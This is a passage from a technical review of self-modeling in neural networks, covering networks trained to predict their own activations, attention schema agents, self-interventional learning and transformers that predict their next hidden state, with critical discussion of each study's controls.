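where λ is the cost of a step and the success probability comes from a learned model of the solver's own performance. The rule raised the stake-weighted score from 0.55, for a policy based on difficulty alone, to 0.70. Replacing the learned model with a hand-written rule cost 0.06. This substitution measures what the monitor adds over a simpler alternative, which Phua's lesion could not do.

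Arrabal-Campos and colleagues also show that such comparisons can easily mislead. A version that monitored its own state to determine when to stop seemed to score 0.92, but it took its answers from a weighted mixture of states, while the models it was compared with used a single state. When the researchers gave all the models the same readout and number of steps, identifying which puzzles needed more steps added only 0.001 to the score.

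## Networks trained to predict their own activations

Phua's agents tolerated noise better after training with a self-model, even when the self-model was switched off. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) focused on this kind of side effect in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*. They trained networks to predict their own activations and measured whether the networks became simpler. They hypothesized that a network gets better at predicting its activations partly by making them easier to predict. The project grew out of attention schema theory, Michael Graziano's proposal that the brain keeps a model of its own attention.

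### The extra outputs

The output layer of an ordinary classifier has one unit for each class. Premakumar and colleagues added one output for each unit of a chosen hidden layer and trained it to match that unit's activation. If a is the list of n activations and â the list of predictions, the loss is

L = w_c L_c + (w_s/n)‖â − a‖²,

where L_c is the classification loss and the weights w_c and w_s set how much each task counts. There is no stop-gradient, so training can change both the predictions and the activations.

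| Task | Network | What it predicts | Values of w_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: handwritten digits | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | The hidden layer | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| CIFAR-10: small colour photographs | ResNet-18, a standard image network, with an added layer of 2,000 units | The added layer and its input | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| IMDB: positive or negative film reviews | Word embeddings and a hidden layer of 128 units | The hidden layer | 100, 500 |

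The researchers trained each version with ten random seeds and compared it with the same network trained without the extra task. In the MNIST and IMDB networks, the extra outputs are computed from the same layer they predict, so the right answer is already in their input. No other part of the network uses the predictions. The researchers removed the extra outputs before measuring complexity so that the networks they compared had identical structures.

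### Two measures of complexity

One measure of a network's complexity is the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in its final layer. When many of these weights are close to zero, much of the layer's input has little effect on the output. But the spread also depends on the scale of the activations. In many networks, doubling every activation in a hidden layer and halving the weights applied to them leaves the outputs exactly the same. A narrower spread is therefore weak evidence of a simpler network.

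The other measure is the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which depends on how many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well as the trained ones. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and λ is the RLCT.

If a network has two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight has no effect on it, and the settings with a loss below ε form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. The second network has as many weights as the first but effectively uses only one. On their project page, Premakumar and colleagues describe the RLCT (λ) as essentially a count of the parameters a model truly uses, though in these examples each such parameter adds ½.

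Nobody can calculate the RLCT exactly for most real networks, so the researchers estimated it by taking random steps around the trained weights and recording how much the loss rose. They chose the settings by judging loss curves by eye. A standard check on the sampling gave poor values, which they attribute to keeping the step size constant. Small differences between their estimates may therefore be unreliable.

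### Simpler networks with similar accuracy

In all three tasks, the self-modeling networks had a narrower spread of final-layer weights and a lower RLCT. Raising w_s generally lowered the RLCT further. It usually narrowed the spread too, but not consistently on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on new examples hardly changed for most MNIST networks, did not improve on CIFAR-10, and rose slightly on IMDB.

The exceptions were MNIST networks with 64 or 128 hidden units and w_s at 20 or 50, which failed to learn the digits properly. Their RLCT estimates were unusable because training had not reached a minimum of the loss. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that the self-modeling task interfered with classification. Dividing by n may have contributed, since a w_s of 50 gives each unit's squared error a weight of 0.78 in a layer of 64 units but only 0.10 in a layer of 512.

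The paper does not report how accurately the networks predicted their own activations. This makes it hard to tell what they learned from the extra task, because a network can do well at it in two very different ways.

### Copying and shrinking

Consider a single hidden unit with activation a, which the network predicts as v times a. The self-modeling loss is

(va − a)² = (v − 1)²a².

This is zero if v is 1, because the output then copies the activation. It is also zero if a is 0, because there is then nothing left to predict.

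The gradient of the loss is 2(v − 1)a² with respect to v and 2(v − 1)²a with respect to a. At a = 2 and v = 0.5, these are −4 and 1. Training moves each quantity against its gradient, so it raises v, which improves the copy, and lowers a, which shrinks the activation. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes v to 0.9 and a to 1.9, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.036.

In this case the prediction error falls mainly because the network learns to copy the activation. If we treat a as a number that training can adjust directly and make the steps very small, the quantity a² − (v − 1)² stays constant. It starts at 3.75, so training ends with v = 1 and a = √3.75, or about 1.94. But if training starts from a = 0.5 and v = 0, the activation shrinks to zero while v rises only to 0.13. The outcome depends on whether the activation is initially larger than the size of the copying error, |v − 1|.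 In a real network, the classification loss would counteract this shrinking.

The pressure to shrink is proportional to (v − 1)², so it vanishes once copying is perfect (v = 1). After that, the self-modeling loss has no effect on the network, so any simplification it causes must happen before then.

### Activation regularization under another name

The researchers also presented their results in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*. One commenter described a network that always predicts zero while training shrinks its activations. Its self-modeling loss would be ‖a‖², which is activation regularization, a familiar penalty on large activations that involves no self-model.

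Cameron Berg replied for the researchers. If the predictions are â = Wa + b, the loss is

‖(W − I)a + b‖² = ‖Ea + b‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, which copies its input exactly, and E = W − I measures how far W is from copying. With b at zero, the gradient for W is 2EAAᵀ, where the columns of A are the activations for different inputs. It therefore depends on the activations' covariance, meaning how strongly the units respond and which of them respond together. Berg concluded that the network has to learn to predict its changing patterns of activation, which is more than limiting their size.

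Self-modeling does differ mathematically from a uniform penalty. Suppose one activity pattern has a mean square of 4 and another has a mean square of 0.04. If the activations stay fixed and the step size is 0.05, ten steps reduce the copying error to 0.6% of its initial size for the strong pattern but only to 96% for the weak one. The pressure to shrink then falls almost entirely on the weak pattern. A loss that removes weak patterns and spares strong ones could plausibly make a network simpler. But this would still be regularization, and its dependence on covariance is not evidence that the network represents its own states.

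The post also reports that W moves towards the identity matrix but does not reach it, and cites this as evidence that the networks do more than copy. The commenter asked why training would stop before W reached the identity, since the classification outputs have their own weights and copying would not interfere with them. The reply was that training finds local optima, which may not be the best solution overall.

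That explanation doesn't fit the formula. For any given activations, choosing W and b is ordinary linear regression with the targets among the inputs, and linear regression has no inferior local optima. Unfinished training is a more likely explanation. W can also differ from the identity without causing any error. For example, if two units always have the same activation, the network can correctly predict each as the average of the two. Determining whether the networks copy their activations requires the size of the prediction error on real inputs, which the paper does not include.

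The post mentions similar benefits when the network predicts earlier layers. Those networks would be a better test of self-prediction, because later layers transform the information before it reaches the output. The part of the CIFAR-10 task in which the network predicts the input to its added layer would be a better test for the same reason.

### Controls that could settle the dispute

The most direct control replaces the self-modeling loss with a penalty on ‖a‖², applied to the same layer at several strengths. If the penalized networks became just as simple at the same accuracy, self-prediction would not be needed to explain the result. Berg called this comparison a great idea and said the team would add it to their plans. The team has reported no such test on its project page, and no other group appears to have published one.

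One result counts against the simplest form of the objection, that the activations merely shrank. If they had shrunk by half, the classification weights would have had to double to keep the outputs the same, but the distribution of those weights became narrower. The outputs might also have become less extreme, however, which would allow both the activations and the weights to shrink. Reporting the size of the activations and outputs would help distinguish these possibilities.

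Another control is a stop-gradient, whose effect depends on its placement. In the one-unit example, the gradient of 1 on a is the sum of 2 through the target and −1 through the prediction. A stop-gradient on the target alone leaves only the −1, so training would make the activation grow. Treating a as fixed in both the target and the prediction would train only the extra outputs. The rest of the network would develop as if the loss were absent, so this control would show how well such outputs can predict an ordinary network.

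The extra task might also simplify a network just by using up spare capacity, regardless of what it predicts. To check this, researchers could train the extra outputs to predict a different network's activations for the same image. *ALOHA* (2019) ran a similar check on a malware classifier, adding targets that carried no new information to separate the effect of better representations from that of regularization.

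Premakumar and colleagues suggest that self-modeling agents should be easier for others to predict, and therefore better at cooperating. Learning to copy its own activations would not make a network easier for others to predict, because an outsider cannot read those activations. Testing the claim requires a separate network that predicts the activations from the image alone. The error should be measured relative to how much the activations vary, since halving every activation cuts the squared error to a quarter without making the network more predictable.

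A language model trained to predict its own answers can also improve just by becoming more predictable. *Looking Inward* (2024) corrected for this by comparing a model before and after training, using questions chosen so that its answers were equally varied both times. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that a Llama model trained to predict its own answers improved only because it became more predictable.

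### Predicting the effects of changing one's own parts

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) proposes self-interventional learning, in which a system disables or swaps some of its components, measures how its output changes, and fits a model that predicts the effects of changes it has not tried. A network cannot copy these effects from its current activations, because they would occur only if its components changed.

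The main experiments use an artificial circuit with 24 components that turns 12 random numbers into the probability of a yes-or-no answer. Three components are critical. Three pairs are redundant, meaning either member can do the job alone, and three are complementary, meaning they work only while both members are active. In two more pairs, one member is an idle duplicate that can replace the other. The other five components do little or nothing.

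The effect C of a change is the mean squared difference it makes to the output probability, divided by that probability's normal variance. For two components i and j, the interaction is

J = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j).

If disabling either member of a redundant pair has an effect of 0.01 and disabling both has an effect of 0.30, J is 0.28. In a complementary pair, disabling one member is enough to stop the pair from working. If disabling either member has an effect of 0.20 and disabling both also has an effect of 0.20, J is −0.20.

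The learner, which is separate from the circuit, is a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It takes general descriptions of the circuit's components as input, such as their connections and activity, and is trained on the measured effects. An outside researcher with the same measurements could fit the same model. Unlike Premakumar's networks, the circuit stays fixed, so it cannot become easier to predict.

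In the first experiment, Tomaszewski tested 20 versions of the circuit, with 88 interventions on each. The learned model was much better at finding redundant pairs than a rule that adds up individual effects. Its average precision, which is 1 if all the true pairs rank at the top, was 0.54, compared with 0.01 for the rule. For replaceable components, the scores were 0.75 and 0.06. The model failed to find complementary pairs, with a score of 0.02. It identified the critical components perfectly, but so did ranking components by the size of their weights.

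The additive rule predicted the effects of untried pairs more accurately overall, with an average error of 0.004 compared with 0.027 for the learned model, because most pairs hardly interact. On a set of pairs chosen because they do interact, the rule's error was 0.054 and the model's was 0.028. Training on pairs improved the learned model's predictions for untried pairs in general, but not for this set, where a model trained only on single-component changes had an error of 0.021.

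Trying more pairs improved the predictions. Across 30 new versions of the circuit, increasing the number of pairs from 4 to 56 cut the average error from 0.034 to 0.015 and raised the correlation between the predicted and true rankings of the effects from 0.63 to 0.88. Choosing pairs with a hand-written rule worked no better than choosing them at random.

A final experiment on the circuit tested whether the predictions were useful for decisions. The system had to disable one of six candidate pairs while doing as little damage as possible. The table shows average regret, which is 0 for the least damaging choice and 1 for the most damaging.

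| Type of decision | Learned model | Adding individual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Involving redundancy | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Involving complementary pairs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Other | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| All | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Random choices had an average regret of 0.38, so using the model clearly helped. The model's overall advantage over the additive rule was not statistically significant. When Tomaszewski shuffled the training data so that each pair had another pair's effect, the model's average error rose from 0.014 to 0.074, so the model had learned something about particular components beyond the typical size of an effect.

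Tomaszewski also applied the method to trained image classifiers with spare units. A learned model selected which units to duplicate as protection against later damage, and it was compared with a method that selected the best of the duplications it had tried. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the learned model's selections gave accuracy after damage 0.55 percentage points higher than the other method's, across 35 seeds. On CIFAR-10, the difference was 0.03 points across 82 seeds, which is indistinguishable from zero. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training, left the CIFAR-10 network 4.4 points more accurate after damage than the learned model's duplications did.

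## Agents with a model of their own attention

Attention schema theory, which motivated the activation-prediction experiments, concerns a narrower kind of self-model. An attention schema represents what a system is attending to and what attention tends to do, but not the mechanism that produces attention.

### Why a brain might model its attention

Attention schema theory, which Graziano and colleagues first proposed in 2011, starts from the control of movement. To move an arm, the brain relies on a body schema, a constantly updated model of the body's shape and position. The brain also has to control its attention, which selects a few signals for deeper processing, so the theory holds that the brain models its attention too. *The attention schema theory* (Webb and Graziano, 2015) adds that a model of attention would help predict behaviour, because people and animals act on what they attend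 to. For example, a lion that is paying close attention to a person may attack.

The theory is also meant to explain why people say they are aware of things. According to Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, the attention schema leaves out neurons and synapses, just as the body schema leaves out muscles and tendons. A person who relies on it to describe her own attention therefore describes something without physical parts that moves around and takes hold of objects, and she calls it awareness. They call this a caricature because it distorts something real.

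*Illusionism Big and Small* classifies the theory as a version of higher-order theory. When someone sees an apple, the brain's model of the apple is first-order, and its model of attending to the apple is second-order. The brain builds both models automatically, and neither is a deliberate thought.

*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) points out that showing a model of attention helps to control attention does not explain why the model's contents should produce claims of awareness. The evidence linking the model to these claims comes from people. A stimulus can attract someone's attention without her being aware of it, but she then cannot deliberately sustain attention on it, or suppress attention if it is a distraction. The artificial agents built to test the theory make no claims about awareness, so researchers can use them to test only whether such a model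 helps with control and with predicting others.

### Attention in brains and in transformers

Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources and warns that its relationship to attention in machine learning is not always clear. In top-down attention, higher brain regions send signals that change how sensory areas process their input. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) suggests that transformer attention is closer to bottom-up attention, in which early sensory areas react to whatever stands out.

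A transformer's attention weights are the attention itself, so they are not an attention schema. A schema would be a further representation of where those weights are concentrated, which the system could use to predict or change them.

Having attention weights does not guarantee good control of attention. The Stroop task requires naming the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the colour the word names. *CogBattery* (2026) reports that when the two colours conflicted, language models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, while people's fell only from 98% to 93%. Models with at least 27 billion parameters were much less prone to answering with the word itself.

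### Tracking a ball with a spotlight

Wilterson and Graziano trained an agent to catch a falling ball. The agent sees a 10 × 10 grid in which each pixel is randomly black or grey at every step, except inside a 3 × 3 spotlight, where there is no noise. The ball is a single black pixel that falls diagonally and then straight down. At each step the agent moves its spotlight and a paddle, and it gains half a point if the ball is inside the spotlight or loses half a point if it is not. At the end, it gains two points if it catches the ball and loses two if it misses.

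The schema is a second 10 × 10 grid, in which a black square marks the spotlight's position. It contains no information about the ball. The program draws this square, so the agent learns only how to use it. A network with three layers of 200 units reads both grids, along with a memory of what they contained earlier in the game.

After 150,000 training games, five agents with the schema averaged about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking, keeping the ball in the spotlight on 85% of steps. Blanking the second grid during tests made them much worse, but they had never trained with a blank grid. In a more informative control, agents trained with the grid blank from the start reached only about 0.4, or 54% of steps.

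Extra capacity cannot explain the difference, because the network was the same size in both conditions. Extra input might. Wilterson and Graziano reply that the first grid already shows where the spotlight is, since it contains a clear patch surrounded by noise. But noise can look like a clear patch. If each pixel is black with probability p, a random patch of nine pixels has at most one black pixel, as the spotlight does, with probability

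(1 − p)⁹ + 9p(1 − p)⁸.

When p is 0.5, this is about 2%. The spotlight has 63 other possible positions, so on average, more than one of them would also look clear at each step. The agent could rule these out by comparing successive steps, but it would have to learn how, whereas the schema gives it the spotlight's position directly.

The experiment therefore shows that knowing where its attention is helps an agent, but not that the agent needs a separate model to know it. The agent's memory stores the grids but not the agent's moves. A useful control would add a record of those moves, from which the agent could work out the spotlight's position. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or more training might also make the schema unnecessary.

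### Learning to predict and mask attention

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, had agents learn a model of their attention instead of receiving one. Their agents use transformer-style attention to select parts of what they see. The researchers compared five ways of combining this attention with a recurrent module:

| Design | Role of the recurrent module |
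|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Module first | Processes the view before attention does |
| Attention first | Processes what attention has selected |
| Parallel | Processes the view separately from attention |
| Schema | Predicts the output of attention and masks attention scores |

In the schema design, the loss includes the squared difference between the predicted and actual output of attention. The module also produces a binary mask that switches individual attention scores off or leaves them on.

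In one task, a team of agents tried to keep the moving ghosts out of view. In another, two agents cleaned a maze together. The schema design did best in both, but Liu and colleagues call its advantage marginal and their results preliminary. They give the scores only in graphs.

Three of the other designs have the same kind of recurrent module, so its extra memory is unlikely to explain the result. The mask might explain it, because the version of the schema design that masked attention scores did better than versions with no mask or with the mask applied to the agent's actions or to the output of attention. But no version kept that mask and dropped the prediction loss, so the experiment doesn't show that predicting attention helped.

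The module also may not model attention at all, because its target is the information that attention has selected, not where attention is directed. If attention selects a ghost, the module might predict that information by modeling how ghosts move.

### When an agent builds its own schema

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, used the ball game again to test whether an agent would develop a schema without being given one. Their agent also has a second grid with a black square, but the agent decides where the square goes. The square starts at the spotlight's position, and the agent then moves the two separately. It learns these moves only from the rewards for tracking and catching the ball. The researchers also removed the memory of earlier steps, so the agent can use the square to carry information forward.

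The table shows average rewards when half the pixels outside the spotlight are black:

| Condition | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moves the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square always copies the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Square moves randomly after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Square removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Agent trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

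The agent that controlled its own square did as well as the one with an exact copy of the spotlight's position, even though its square often drifted away from the spotlight. To measure what the square contributed, Piefke and colleagues trained separate networks to locate the spotlight. The networks were right 60% of the time from the main grid alone, 61% from the square alone and 81% from both, so the agent could use the square as a hint alongside what it saw.

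Piefke and colleagues count the square as an attention schema because it carries information about the spotlight. This criterion is too weak because even a randomly moving square meets it. A network could locate the spotlight from such a square 40% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance, because the square and the spotlight start in the same place and move down at the same speed.

A square that followed the ball instead of the spotlight could also explain the 61%, because the tracking score implies that the ball was inside the spotlight on about 97% of steps. To test this, a researcher could push the spotlight off the ball partway through a game and see which one the square follows.

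The agent depended on the square most when half the pixels were black. The formula above helps explain why. More noise makes the spotlight easier to find. A random patch looks like the spotlight 30% of the time at 25% noise but only about 0.01% of the time at 75% noise, and when every pixel outside the spotlight is black, the spotlight is obvious. With no noise, the agent can see the ball anywhere, so the spotlight's location hardly matters. A schema is most useful to a system that needs attention but can't easily tell where its attention is.

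### Judging another agent's attention

*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) tested whether a schema also helps with other agents. It adapted Liu and colleagues' schema design to networks that sort photographs into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. A recurrent module reads what attention has selected, predicts the network's final attention, and produces a mask that sets some attention scores to zero. The loss weights classification at 0.95 and attention prediction at 0.05.

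The researchers then froze all but the last part of each network and trained that part on a new task, telling another network's real attention scores from shuffled ones. Chance accuracy is 50%, and each figure averages 27 measurements.

| Judging network | Network that produced the attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Schema | 80.9% |
| Ordinary | Schema | 70.6% |
| Schema | Ordinary | 54.6% |
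| Ordinary | Ordinary | 52.8% |

Farrell and colleagues conclude that a schema makes a network better at judging others' attention and, especially, makes its own attention easier to judge. To check whether the extra components made networks more capable in general, they compared networks with and without one on sorting photographs and on learning a second sorting task. The schema networks did no better on either.

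This control rules out a general advantage from the mask, but the mask could still help on this task because it makes attention sparser, and shuffling may break up the pattern of zeros in an easily detectable way. A better control would keep the module and the mask but set the weight of the prediction loss to zero.

The benefit to the judging network was also limited. A schema raised its accuracy by 10 points when the other network had one too, but by less than 2 points, about the size of the statistical error, when the other network had none. If modeling its own attention had taught the network about attention in general, the schema should have helped in both cases.

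In another experiment, two networks painted a picture together over many turns. On each turn, each network chose pixels without seeing its partner's current choice. Their shared reward was

R = 0.5 × (new pixels) / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels).

Teams of two schema networks averaged 2.04, mixed teams 1.91 and ordinary teams 1.76. Teammates overlapped on an average of 54.5, 54.9 and 57.8 pixels respectively. In mixed teams, the schema network came to paint few pixels while its partner painted more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema network had become easier to predict, but a partner that paints little is easy to avoid even if its choices are unpredictable. As in the judging task, no network had the mask without the prediction loss.

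### A simplified model or an accurate one

Each attention head in Farrell and colleagues' networks computes 66,049 scores (257 × 257) for a single image. A self-modeling objective that targeted these scores would reward the network for predicting all of them, including differences that don't affect its answer. An attention schema needs to represent only the features of attention that help with control. Wilterson and Graziano's version represents only the position of the attention spotlight, not its effect of removing noise.

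Simplification is also essential to the theory's account of awareness. If a person's self-model accurately described her neurons, it would give her no reason to think of her awareness as something nonphysical. A network that perfectly predicted its own attention scores would therefore lack the simplification that the theory uses to explain human claims about awareness. A low prediction error is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to have an attention schema.

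Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, gave a transformer a module that compresses attention scores into entries from a limited codebook, reconstructs the scores from those entries, and adds the reconstruction to the originals. The module has to discard detail, unlike a network that can copy its activations. It raised accuracy from 79% to 97% when a network had to answer two different questions about clusters of dots, but made almost no difference on identifying eye diseases (83.44% and 83.46%).

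The ordinary networks in these comparisons lacked the module's extra layers, so the gains may not come from the codebook. A test on language tasks was even less fair, because Saxena and colleagues reset the last layer of the ordinary language model to random weights but kept the pretrained weights in the model with the module.

### Testing for a schema in language models

Researchers have also asked whether language models develop an attention schema without a designer adding one. *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (Normandale, Afsharnia et al., 2026) argues that the largest models already show signs of observing and controlling their attention. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper et al., 2026), which Graziano worked on, provides related evidence that models sometimes get back on topic after researchers disturb their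 activations. But a model could correct an off-topic answer without representing its attention.

Normandale and colleagues also say that attention schemas have consistently improved cooperation between artificial agents. They cite all four of the studies above, but in two of those studies the agent plays alone.

Their main contribution is a test they propose but have not yet run. Researchers would search a language model for an internal variable that seems to represent its attention, then alter that variable. If this predictably changed both what the model prioritizes and what it reports about itself, it would be evidence that the model's reports depend on a self-model and do not merely repeat how people in the training data talk about themselves.

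The test would need another control, because changing a model's attention also changes what it writes, and the model might base its report on that text. Researchers could instead alter the suspected schema while holding the attention weights fixed. If the model then reported a shift of attention that had not happened, its report would depend on the schema rather than the attention.

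## Transformers trained to predict their next hidden state

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research train a transformer to predict its entire next hidden state, whereas an attention schema leaves out most of the mechanism it models. Attention lets a transformer look back at any earlier token, so it never has to summarize the text in a single state. The researchers designed their method, Next-Latent Prediction (NextLat), to encourage it to do so.

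### The predictor and its three losses

Let hₜ be the transformer's final-layer state at token xₜ. NextLat adds a small network, the predictor, that receives hₜ and the token that actually comes next. It outputs a change f, and its guess at the next state is

ĥₜ₊₁ = hₜ + f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁).

The networks of Premakumar and colleagues, which predicted activations from the same moment, could largely copy them. The NextLat predictor doesn't receive the state it has to predict. Training minimizes

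L = L_token + λ_h L_state + λ_KL L_KL.

- L_token is the ordinary next-token loss.
- L_state is the distance between ĥₜ₊₁ and hₜ₊₁. It grows with the square of small errors but only linearly for large ones.
- L_KL compares the token probabilities that the output head computes from ĥₜ₊₁ with those it computes from hₜ₊₁, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

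Suppose the true state gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the predicted state gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. An error in the predicted state that leaves the token probabilities unchanged adds nothing to L_KL but still adds to L_state. The predictor can also run for several steps on its own outputs, with the added losses averaged over the steps.

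Both added losses have a stop-gradient on the true state hₜ₊₁, so training can lower them by improving the predictor or by putting more useful information into hₜ, but not directly by making hₜ₊₁ easier to predict. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, shows that if a language model's hidden state stopped varying, the output head could do no better than assign each token a probability equal to its overall frequency.

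Because the next-token loss also discourages this, Teoh and colleagues tested whether the stop-gradient was necessary. In models trained on short stories, removing it from L_state made the next states slightly easier to predict but less informative about later words. On two reasoning tasks, they found that the stop-gradient was essential for high accuracy.

### Why exact prediction requires a summary of the past

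A hidden state is a belief state if it contains everything in the text so far that bears on the rest of the text. Formally,

P(rest of the text | hₜ) = P(rest of the text | x₁, …, xₜ).

A transformer can predict every next token perfectly without having belief states. Suppose every text is either "A x x A" or "B x x B". After "A x", the next token is certain to be x, so the hidden state at that position need not contain the A. One token later, attention can retrieve the first A to predict the last one.

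NextLat prevents a transformer from having the same state after "A x" and "B x" if "A x x" and "B x x" are followed by different tokens. The states after "A x x" and "B x x" must differ because the next tokens do. The predictor has to compute each of these states from the previous state and an x. Since the x is the same in both texts, the previous states must differ too.

Teoh and colleagues prove the general result by working backwards in the same way, assuming that both next-token prediction and state prediction are exact:

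1. Before the last token, only one token remains. The hidden state gives its exact probabilities, so it is a belief state.
2. Suppose hₖ₊₁ is a belief state. The output head computes the right probabilities for xₖ₊₁ from hₖ. For each possible xₖ₊₁, the predictor computes hₖ₊₁, which determines the right probabilities for everything after it.
3. Multiplying these probabilities gives the right probability for every continuation from hₖ alone. So hₖ is a belief state, and the argument repeats back to the first token.

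The proof needs only one-step predictions. It guarantees that the state is sufficient but not that it is compact, since a state that stored the whole text word for word would also be a belief state. Real networks also always have some error. Hong shows that a low state-prediction loss alone does not guarantee good token predictions, and that a transformer can predict tokens optimally while a part of its state that the output head ignores changes unpredictably.

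*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that training a transformer to predict the next token, or several tokens ahead, can fail to produce belief states. However, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found them in ordinary transformers trained on data from a small artificial process with hidden states. A linear projection of the final residual stream closely matched the beliefs that an ideal observer would have about the process.

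### Maps, sums and paths

Teoh and colleagues compared NextLat with ordinary next-token training and two methods that predict later tokens directly. Multi-token prediction uses a separate output for each later token. Joint multi-token prediction predicts each later token given the tokens in between.

In one experiment, transformers learned from random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. Every model always chose a legal turn when given a familiar kind of route, so the researchers used harder tests. One was compression, which is how often a model continues in the same way after two different routes to the same intersection. They also measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions the hidden states occupy.

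| Training | Valid new routes | Valid routes with forced detours | Compression | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 85.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 95.0% | 0.64 | 57.7 |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 87.0% | 0.32 | 215.8 |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 95.0% | 0.71 | 52.7 |

Multi-token prediction equalled NextLat on detours and came close on effective rank, although the paper describes NextLat as better than every baseline on every metric. NextLat's clearest advantage was in compression, the test closest to the definition of a belief state.

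The Countdown task requires combining four numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50, for example, one can divide 90 × 8 by 50 − 20. Ordinary training solved 33.1% of problems and the Belief State Transformer, which trains a second transformer to read the text from the other end, solved 42.3%. The other methods depended on how many extra steps they predicted during training:

| Training | 1 extra step | 4 extra steps | 8 extra steps |
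|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token | 39.2% | 49.7% | 57.3% |
| Joint multi-token | 39.0% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| NextLat | 54.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% |

NextLat with one step did nearly as well as multi-token prediction with eight, but was only slightly ahead when both used eight. With one step, the state-prediction loss L_state alone raised accuracy to 50.7% and L_KL alone raised it to 38.2%, so most of the gain came from predicting the state.

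In a planning task, the model receives the connections of a star-shaped graph and has to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The hard part is choosing the right arm at the start. NextLat was the only method to solve close to 100% of problems at all three graph sizes. The Belief State Transformer solved the two smaller sizes.

### Language modeling and faster inference

The benefits were much smaller in language models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. With two-step prediction, NextLat averaged 59.2% on standard tests, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training. But it was slightly worse at predicting the next token, with a perplexity of 10.88 versus 10.52 (lower is better).

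The larger gain was in speed. The transformer can run without the predictor, but the predictor can also draft text for it. Starting from the current state, the output head proposes a token, the predictor computes the next state, and they repeat this for several tokens. The transformer then checks the whole draft at once, which is faster than producing the tokens one by one. This made inference 3.3 times faster on books and 2.4 times faster on code. Multi-token models trained with the same two extra steps were at most 1.9 times faster. With four extra steps, the joint version was 2.6 times faster on code, beating NextLat there but not elsewhere.

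Drafts can't grow indefinitely long, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction and errors build up. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) added a second predictor that works on summaries of several states, which reduced the errors at longer range. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, its one-billion-parameter models scored 8.8% with ordinary training, 9.2% with multi-token prediction, 10.6% with NextLat and 11.3% with the second predictor. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) reports similar drift when recurrent networks are trained on one-step changes in a transformer's memory. A short further phase of training the recurrent network on its own outputs corrected the drift.

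Three of the five researchers behind the hierarchical method had also worked on NextLat. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026), by a separate group, used NextLat in small models trained on 10 million words. NextLat improved accuracy on five of seven language tasks after fine-tuning, and the models' predictions matched human reading behaviour better. A change to the attention mechanism had a larger effect on grammar than NextLat did.

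### Prediction error as a measure of computation

In *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) studied the hidden states a network fails to predict. They wanted to measure how much interesting computation a model does on a text. Next-token loss is a poor measure of this because random text has a high loss but gives the model nothing to work out.

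They inserted an extra layer in the middle of a network. An encoder turns each hidden state hₜ into a noisy code zₜ, and a decoder reconstructs the state from the code for the layers above. Another component predicts zₜ from the earlier codes alone. The prediction loss is

KL( q(zₜ | hₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) ),

where q is the encoder's distribution and p is the predicted one. If the code is a single number, both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 2 apart, the loss is 2²/2 = 2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Training adds this to the next-token loss, so unexpected information carries a cost, and the network should keep it only if it improves later token predictions enough.

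The researchers trained networks on four kinds of sequence: memorized strings, strings from memorized rules, strings from new rules that the network had to infer from context, and random tokens. Random tokens had the highest next-token loss, but only the new rules produced a high hidden-state loss. More complex new rules produced a higher hidden-state loss, even after the researchers controlled for next-token loss (r = 0.37).

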